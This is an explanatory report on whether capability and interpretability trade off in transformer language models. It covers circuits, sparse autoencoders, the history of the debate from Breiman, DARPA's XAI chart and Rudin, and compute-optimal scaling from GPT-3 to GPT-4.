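# Whether Capability and Interpretability Trade Off in Transformer Language Models

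## What the trade-off claim says, and how its two sides are measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all large language models today use a design called the transformer. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions on a large body of text. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out how the trained model makes its predictions, since no one wrote the rules it uses.

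Many people assume that capability and interpretability trade off. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) dispute this assumption in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, where they say that researchers treat interpretability as "a tax on capability". *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defends the assumption on principle. It argues that language has a complex and unknown structure, that only a very expressive model can capture it, and that a highly complex model is uninterpretable "by definition". Under that definition, no experiment could ever find a capable model that people understand. Most experimental work takes a more useful approach, measuring capability and interpretability separately and checking whether one falls as the other rises.

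### One token's path through a transformer

A good model should continue the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations for how a transformer computes its next word from the text.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common strings of characters, each with its own number. Short words are usually one token, and longer ones may be several. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding, which is a list of numbers learned in training.

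The last token is "to". Its embedding, together with some information about its position, is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. At this point the vector at "to" contains no information about Mary, so the layers have to bring it in.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions through several attention heads that work in parallel. In each head, the model multiplies the vector at "to" by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at "to" and every earlier position by another learned matrix to get keys. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to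 one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at all those positions, passes it through further learned matrices, and adds the result to the stream at "to". If most of the weight falls on "Mary", information about Mary arrives at "to". Attention also resolves ambiguity. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both sport and animals, then lose the traces of animals if "baseball" came earlier.

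The second part, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately and contains many hidden units. Each unit takes the dot product of the stream x with its own learned vector a, then applies a simple non-linear function g to get a number, n = g(x · a). The layer then adds n times the unit's second learned vector, b, to the stream. In effect, each unit detects a pattern in the stream and responds by adding information to it.

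After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "to" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 100,000 sentences built like this one. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

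Every head and every feed-forward layer adds to the same vector, so the final logits are an exact sum of contributions, one per component. This makes a model easier to analyze, but only to a point, because what a late component adds depends non-linearly on what earlier ones added. Anyone with a copy of the model can inspect every arithmetic step, but people lack a description of those steps that is short enough to reason with.

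### Neurons, features and circuits

In this report, a *neuron* is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, the n in the formula above. Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes two such neurons in a small model trained on Python code. One is positive on both single and double opening quotation marks, and the other is positive on double ones and negative on single ones.

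Most neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The paper points out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

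A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in its vector of activations, or a weighted mix of neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No neuron in the model responds specifically to Arabic script. The feature combines at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A leading explanation for this mismatch between features and neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

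A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. The circuit Wang and colleagues traced for the Mary and John sentences has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. Others then steer attention at the final token away from "John", and a last group attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To test this account, the researchers used *ablation*, which means switching off part of a model, or fixing it at its average value, to see what depends on it. They took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. When they ablated the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally don't copy it began to do so, which shows that removing a part can change the mechanism under study.

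### Measuring capability

Researchers measure capability in two main ways. The first is *loss*, the average error of a model's predictions of the next token. The loss for a single prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Mary", the loss is 0.71 when the model gave it a probability of 49%, and 0.11 when the model gave it 90%. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on, and a lower average is better.

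A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of questions that the model answers correctly. Benchmark score and loss can diverge even on the Mary and John sentences. GPT-2 small would score 99.3% on a benchmark that tested only which of the two names comes next. A better model that assigned 90% probability to "Mary" could hardly score higher, although its loss on that token would be far lower.

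Within one research project, lower loss usually comes with higher benchmark scores. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots benchmark results against loss for models of several sizes and training strategies, and the results all fall on a single curve. The relationship is looser in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), where all seven altered training methods beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0%, but the method with the lowest loss ranked second in accuracy.

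Loss and task performance can diverge for several reasons. Loss is an average over all tokens in all documents, which, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out, differs from the loss on the answers to a given task. A model can therefore improve on arithmetic while its average loss barely changes. On hard benchmarks, small models score close to chance whatever their loss, so their scores don't reflect real differences between them. Training data also matter, since *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) found a different relation between training loss and test error for each training dataset.

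Even with the same data, equal loss does not guarantee equal ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.6088 did noticeably worse after fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks) than two versions with higher losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, that differed from it in one training setting. An architecture change made for interpretability might also affect later performance in ways the loss does not reflect. A small rise in loss is still a reasonable first estimate of how much capability such a change sacrifices, but a careful experiment also reports benchmark scores.

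### Three meanings of transparency

People use "transparency" to mean at least three things. The first is understanding which parts of a model compute what. The second is being able to read the model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. The third is disclosure, where a developer publishes information about the model, such as its training data, size, training method or parameters.

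A model's written explanation need not match the computation that produces its answer, because ordinary training does nothing to couple the two, as Madsen and colleagues point out. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers "Austin". Keller and Eisenmann recount how researchers traced the features behind this answer and found an intermediate step for Texas. The researchers learned this from the model's internals, without relying on anything it wrote. A model might also write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", but that text alone would not show that it reached the answer through those steps.

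Disclosing a model's details lets people study it but doesn't ensure that they will understand it. The parameters of GPT-2 small have been public for years, yet Wang and colleagues' account of how it handles one type of sentence failed the hardest of their own tests. A company could also keep a model secret and understand it fairly well. The trade-off claims in this report are about understanding a model's internals.

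### Measuring interpretability

The field accepts no single measure of interpretability comparable to loss. The most direct method is to have people rate how interpretable a model's components are, and Bricken and colleagues trusted no other metric more. One member of their team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The rater saw examples from the full range of each one's activity and scored each band of activity separately, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to a single thing when only their strongest responses are inspected. Scores depended on how confident, specific and consistent an explanation the rater could form, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, while the median band of a feature's activity scored 12. The gap is large, but it comes from one person's 412 ratings, and nobody could rate a whole large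 model this way.

Automated scoring reduces the human labour needed. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and then to predict from the explanation how active the neuron would be on samples of text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

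Even high scores are less reliable than they appear. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 neurons that had scored at least 0.8 and wrote new test sentences for each. The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten text samples, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. "2001" will almost never appear in them, so the explanation gets a perfect score even though half of it is wrong. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' values between inputs and found no evidence that the model's answers changed as the explanations implied.

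Another check is to score a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random parameters and in many settings got scores similar to those for trained models. In at least one earlier case, human inspection revealed a difference that automated scores can miss. Bricken and colleagues inspected features from a scrambled version of their own small model and could make little sense of them, apart from features for single tokens.

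Circuit size is used to assess a whole behaviour, unlike the measures so far, which are used to assess parts one at a time. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in Python, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they ablated as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, then counted the remaining connections. In one of their models, the string-closing circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. The count depends on how good the pruning procedure is and on the target loss, since a stricter target needs a larger circuit. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy", and spent about a working day on each of three circuits to check that a person could follow them.

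Finally, researchers can replace part of the model with its explanation and measure how much performance survives. Bricken and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then compared the model's loss with the layer intact, switched off, and replaced. The replacement kept 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides, and a much larger dictionary kept 94.5%. These figures don't show how well people understand the features, because the replacement uses each feature's exact activity whether or not anyone can say what the feature means. A much stricter test would use the activity that the written explanations predict. The team roughly estimated that a naive version of this test with 100,000 features would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens.

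These measures can disagree widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the model's loss is 4.0 without the layer and 3.0 with it. Ninety of the neurons each respond to one plain thing, such as a weekday or a French article, so raters give them top marks and written explanations predict their activity almost perfectly. The other ten are so polysemantic that nobody can interpret them. When a researcher replaces the activity of the ninety with what their explanations predict and holds the other ten at their averages, the loss is 3.8. The explanations have therefore kept 0.2 of the layer's 1.0 improvement, or 20%. The researcher then finds that the smallest circuit that closes a quotation needs only two neurons, both from the other ten. The layer does very well on ratings and badly on replacement, and its circuit is small but unreadable, so whether the model counts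 as interpretable depends on the measure chosen.

### The three claims

"More capable models are less interpretable" can mean several things, and different experiments bear on them.

The *scaling claim* is that models become harder to interpret as they become more capable. Testing it requires applying the same measure to a series of models that share a design and training data but differ in capability. The claim gains support if the smallest circuit for closing a quotation keeps growing along the series, or if raters can make sense of fewer and fewer units, and it loses support if the results stay level or improve. "Harder" can refer to each part or to the whole model. A model with ten times as many neurons takes ten times as much labelling even when each neuron is just as readable, so per-part and whole-model results can point in opposite directions.

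The *coverage claim* is that existing methods explain a smaller share of what larger models do. It is a claim about the tools as much as about the models. A fall in the share of neurons with good explanations, or in the share of performance kept after replacement, would support it, and a steady or rising share would count against it. OpenAI reported that its neuron explanations worked poorly on larger models, which supports the coverage claim for that one method. This result supports the scaling claim only if no other method would do better, which is far from certain, because Bricken and colleagues raised the median rating from 0 to 12 within a single model by examining features instead of neurons. A steady share can also mislead, because the unexplained part of a very capable model may contain exactly the abilities that a small model lacks.

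The *design-cost claim* is that, at a fixed training budget, making a model easier to interpret makes it less capable. The budget is usually *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The right test compares two models trained on the same data with the same compute, one of which has a constraint meant to make it readable. Kerce and Fox (2026) ran such a comparison at 29 million parameters in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*. Loss rose by 8% when the attention heads were fully independent of one another, and by 2.5% when limited communication between them was allowed. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) also reports a "modest interpretability tax" for a GPT-2-scale design.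 Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without an added layer of labelled concepts at several levels of compute. They counted the added layer's operations in the budget, which a fair test requires.

A higher loss in the constrained model supports the design-cost claim for that design. Evidence against the claim must show both that the loss gap disappears and that the constrained model is measurably easier to interpret, since a constraint that doesn't improve interpretability can't test whether the two trade off. A single design that meets both conditions would refute the claim as a general rule, but any number of designs with higher loss would leave open the possibility that someone will find a better one.

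One of these claims can be true while another is false. Every readable model might be slightly weaker than its unconstrained counterpart, and readable models might still become easier to interpret as they grow. The design-cost claim would then be true and the scaling claim false, at least for that family of models. Madsen and colleagues report a pattern of this kind.

Comparing released models cannot settle the design-cost claim, because they differ in data, compute, architecture and fine-tuning all at once, and nobody has trained the matching unconstrained models that would show how much capability an interpretable design loses. Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap may be due entirely to the interpretability constraint or entirely to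 the smaller compute budget. The constraint may also have reduced performance by more than the gap, with better data making up for part of the loss.

Selection also biases the evidence, because frontier developers choose designs for capability, and hardly anyone has spent a frontier budget on a design chosen for interpretability. The most capable released models would therefore be hard to interpret even if interpretable designs could be just as capable.

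## Where the assumption of a trade-off came from

Statisticians were arguing about accuracy and interpretability long before large language models existed. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman divided his profession into two groups. Members of the first assume that a fairly simple equation plus random noise produced the data, fit the equation's coefficients, and draw conclusions from them. Members of the second treat the process behind the data as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first group and wanted more of them to join the second, though he thought that more accurate algorithms were generally harder to interpret.

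### Breiman's trees and forests

Breiman's main example was the decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to a prediction. He once showed Colorado judges a large tree that predicted how long criminal cases would take. One branch separated District N, where delays were longer, and as he left, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had known District N was slow. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

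A random forest predicts better than a single decision tree. It has 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness, which vote on the answer. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task and from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten ZIP-code digits. But hardly anyone can follow the votes of 100 trees, so he gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works, which is the order post-hoc interpretability follows today.

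Breiman measured the error rates, but the interpretability grades were his own judgement. His single trees came from CART, a 1984 method that picks questions by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best overall tree. A better tree of the same size may therefore have existed. The gap in error rate between tree and forest also varied a great deal across datasets. On a diabetes dataset, the forest got 24.2% of cases wrong and the single tree 25.3%.

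*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts a reply to the paper from Bruce Hoadley, a statistician who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. Hoadley had found that his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and nothing he added to the scorecard improved it. Breiman answered that the Fair Isaac method was an exception.

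### The DARPA chart

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The invitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability but includes no measurements to support this. As examples, it ranks deep learning among the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees among the least accurate and most explainable.

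A day later the programme's manager presented the idea to bidders as a chart. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plotted the main types of machine-learning model on two unnumbered axes, prediction accuracy and "Explainability (notional)".

The chart was not based on data, and DARPA's staff never claimed it was. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call it a "notional graph", and by then they wrote only that there "seems to be" a tension. Turek's later DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, also label it "notional". Gunning used the chart to ask for new methods that would be more explainable and still perform well, including deep networks modified to learn explainable features. This purpose is easy to miss when the chart appears alone, but the request would make little sense if the trade-off were unavoidable.

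### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known criticism of the chart in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objected first that nobody could say what experiment would produce such a figure. The axes have no units, and it would hardly be fair to compare a tree-building method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability.

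Her second objection was empirical. When data come as a table of meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules had similar error rates. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

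- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three priors

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. The example is weaker evidence about complexity than it appears, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published it. Rudin also makes the broader claim that standard machine-learning methods predict rearrest no better than interpretable ones, which is more relevant to the trade-off.

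Rudin then argued that interpretability can raise accuracy. She had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using inspection records, repair tickets and cable accounts that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Much larger gains came when the team read the models, found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it, and tried again. A chart that compares methods on one fixed dataset doesn't show these gains.

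She also rejected Breiman's remedy of explaining an accurate model afterwards, by which she meant building a simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation matched perfectly, nobody would need the original, and if it matches 90% of the time, it explains a tenth of cases wrongly. It may also reach the same answers in a different way. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so an imitation of a rearrest model could use race to match its predictions even if the original never did. A similar worry applies to the tools for interpreting language models. In the sparse-autoencoder replacement that kept 79% of a layer's contribution, the missing 21% might matter for the behaviour that someone wants to check.

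Rudin does accept that interpretability has a cost, but she places it in the work of finding the model. Her method searches for the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where λ sets how much error the designer will accept to make the model one rule shorter. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Finding the best model under this formula is computationally hard in general, although her group's software solved the Broward County case in under a minute. Researchers who believe in the trade-off, she adds, often don't try, and then nobody finds the simple model.

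### The argument from many good models

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that a good simple model exists. It starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

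Breiman used the effect to criticise statisticians who trusted the story told by a single equation. Rudin used it against his Occam dilemma. The set of all models whose error is close to the best is now called the Rashomon set, and her argument about it runs as follows:

1. Many outcomes are partly random. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict them perfectly.
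2. This noise makes it harder to tell which models are really better. It also punishes very flexible models, which fit accidents in the training data, so analysts have to restrict themselves to simpler ones.
3. The Rashomon set is therefore large. It is likely to contain some complex models along with everything close to them.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complex ones. Close to a wiggly curve there is usually a smoother one that makes nearly the same predictions.
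5. Some of the models in the set are therefore likely to be simple.

A rough calculation illustrates the second step. If a model's true error rate is 25%, its measured error on 1,000 test cases will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so a simple model that is half a point worse would be very hard to distinguish from it. If the true error rate is 1%, the measured error will typically be off by only 0.3 points, and the same half-point difference starts to be detectable.

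The argument requires enough noise in the data and a simple class of models that approximates the complex one well. These conditions seem to hold for Breiman's diabetes data, where even the random forest got a quarter of cases wrong, but not for his letter and digit data, where the forest cut the error by well over half.

### Whether it carries over to language

Rudin does not claim that it does. She calls a problem non-noisy when the input determines the answer, as when a photograph either contains a chair or doesn't, and she puts vision and language in this group. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate on such problems and says the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

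For language models this classification is only partly right. An arithmetic question has one answer, but the next token of ordinary text is often uncertain. After "John gave a drink to", a writer might continue with "Mary", "the" or "his". Next-token prediction is therefore noisy by Rudin's definition, but simple models do not match large ones at it.

One likely reason is the amount of data. Chance variation shrinks with more test cases, and on 100 million independent cases the 1.4 points in the earlier calculation would fall to about 0.004. Developers can therefore detect very small differences between language models, and they have enough training text to support very flexible ones. The approximation step is also in doubt. A credit table's columns already mean something to people, but a language model has to build its own features from tokens, and no known family of short, readable programs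 comes close to what it computes.

A weaker version of the argument may still hold. Many transformers with different parameters can reach about the same loss, and some of them may be easier to understand than others. Rudin similarly thinks designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Concept bottleneck models, which route predictions through labelled concepts, are one attempt to do this. But for language, researchers can only hope that some of the networks that perform well are readable, and nothing in particular about ordinary training would lead to one that is.

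### A direct measurement

Most of this debate took for granted that trees and linear equations are easier to understand than forests. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on people in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained several kinds of model to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, and several to predict which of 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, would reach at least $645,000. They then ran two studies of 168 people each, one with education workers and one with people from the property business.

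Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one black box. The interpretable model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest. Some participants also saw SHAP explanations for it, which estimate how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. Participants had to predict the model's output for a given student or house and name the feature that mattered most in the model.

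The table gives the accuracy of the main models. "Top-quarter precision" is the share of correct predictions among the 25% of cases that a model ranked highest, which matters when a school can tutor only a quarter of its students.

| Model | Shown to participants | Students: accuracy | Students: top-quarter precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: top-quarter precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
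| Random forest (black box) | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The best black box and the best interpretable model had almost the same accuracy in both cases, but the best black box led by seven points on top-quarter precision for houses. The loss in capability from using an interpretable model was therefore negligible or substantial, depending on the metric.

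Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how well people understood black-box and interpretable models on either task, and participants rated the interpretable ones as more confusing. People were worst at naming the most important feature when they had the decision tree, often because they picked the feature at the top.

These results don't show that forests are as transparent as trees. Every participant, including those with a black box, received a list of the model's most important features, so the second task was partly a test of reading that list. Some participants also misunderstood the task and named the most important feature for the individual case. The seven-point lead belonged to XGBoost, which no participant saw. The study measured whether people could tell what a model does after a few minutes with it, whereas researchers who study circuits want to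 know how the model does it and will spend days finding out. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to treat a model's simple structure as proof that people understand it.

### Olah's curve

Breiman and DARPA imagined that interpretability only falls as models get stronger. Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, conjectured that it falls, rises and falls again, as Hubinger (2019) describes in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

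The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret from their coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. With more capacity, models can represent the right concepts, and their features become crisper. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to reverse around human-level performance, as models began to use concepts that are still crisp but alien to people. Evan Hubinger, who stressed that this was his own reading of Olah's views, thought this last decline in interpretability might disappear if AI helped people interpret the model.

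If the curve is right, the scaling claim is true in some ranges of capability and false in others, but the evidence for the curve is thin. In a comment on the post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah says he drew it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He had noticed that a digit-recognition model is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one, and that larger image models get easier again. He calls these observations unsystematic and lists other possible causes. Smaller models may overfit their data, which may make features harder to read, or they may have more superposition. The pattern may also be specific to vision, or to the models he happened to study.

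Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve fits language models. In an exchange reproduced in the same post, he notes that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while one-layer transformers are fairly easy, and easier than large ones. The post's author replied that one-layer transformers might be on the first peak, with today's large models still in the valley. The conjecture is weak because almost any result can fit the curve unless someone fixes in advance where each model belongs on the horizontal axis. Measuring how readable neurons are in models of different sizes is a better test.

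A commenter on the post proposed plotting the total amount of capability that people can explain on the vertical axis instead. A tiny transformer may be almost fully understood but do very little. Researchers might explain more behaviour in a larger model but a smaller share of the total, in which case the coverage claim would hold even as understanding grew.

### The two positions in 2026

Rudin has not softened her view. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview with Scallan (2026), she blames a "mystique" around black boxes for the belief that complex models must be more accurate. She says the data for loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support such complex models. She and her collaborators now have mathematical results showing why, under very general conditions, simple models match complex ones when there is noise. She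 describes the Rashomon set as a sea of good models. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that is simple, fair, or whatever else the designer needs.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, from June 2026, treats the trade-off as real. The physicists who wrote it liken interpretability to description length, so a model is less interpretable if it takes more to write down what it does. On that view, more expressive models tend to be less interpretable whatever the data, and scientists should decide how much expressiveness and interpretability they need. For example, a fast substitute for a slow simulation can be opaque if its predictions match the simulation's, but a claimed discovery has to be open to inspection.

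Rudin argues that noisy problems often don't need an expressive model, and the physicists argue that an expressive model is hard to interpret. Both can be true, and developers do seem to need an expressive model for language. It remains an open question whether a long description must also be unreadable. According to Hubinger, Olah expected that a full translation of a neural network into code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but that people could still understand it.

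## How language models changed between 2020 and 2023

Developers mainly used more training computation to give language models the expressiveness that language seems to need. Between 2020 and 2023, the best models went from failing most of a broad academic exam to scoring close to experts, while their internal design changed only modestly. Newer models have since surpassed them. In late 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

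### Six models and one exam

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. DeepMind followed with Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), and Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA came next, and then GPT-4, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The table lists the largest version of each model.

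| Model | Developer, year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 6.31 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.76 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
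| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.3% |
| LLaMA | Meta, 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21.5 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | withheld | withheld | withheld | withheld | 86.4% |

Most of these figures come from the models' developers. GPT-3's MMLU score, which Rae and colleagues quote, comes from the benchmark's creators. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) also lists PaLM's size and token count, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) also gives its compute. LLaMA's compute is estimated as six times its parameter count times its token count.

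MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions from real exams in 57 subjects, including high-school chemistry, clinical knowledge, international law and abstract algebra. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. In the usual version, the model sees five questions with their answers before answering a new one. People recruited online averaged 34.5%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced the benchmark, estimates from published exam results that experts would average 89.8%.

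MMLU scores depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. When Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with smaller models trained on the same data, size helped most in subjects such as medicine and the humanities and least in mathematics and logic. Gopher did worse than one of the smaller models on high-school mathematics. A higher MMLU average can therefore be largely the result of storing more facts. Scores still rose faster than forecasters in a prize competition expected. In 2021 they predicted that the best model would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022.

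### Why a smaller model won

Gopher and Chinchilla make a useful pair because they used about the same amount of compute. Brown and colleagues explain where the six in the compute formula comes from. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. For the two models this gives:

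- Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 5.04 × 10²³
- Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³

The formula is approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat Gopher and Chinchilla as having the same training compute, 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Rae and colleagues' higher figure for Gopher includes recalculating intermediate results to save memory. By any of these counts, the two models used similar amounts of compute, yet Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four.

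Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted this. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on different amounts of text, and asked which size gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. One of their three methods was to fix the compute and vary the size. Very small models did badly because they lacked capacity, very large ones did badly because the budget ran out before they had seen enough text, and the best size lay in between. Another method was to fit a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

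L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on limited text. For Gopher, the size penalty is about 0.05 and the data penalty about 0.25, so limited text raised its loss far more than limited size did. For Chinchilla, the penalties are about 0.08 and 0.16. Its smaller size added 0.03 to the loss, and its extra training text removed 0.09.

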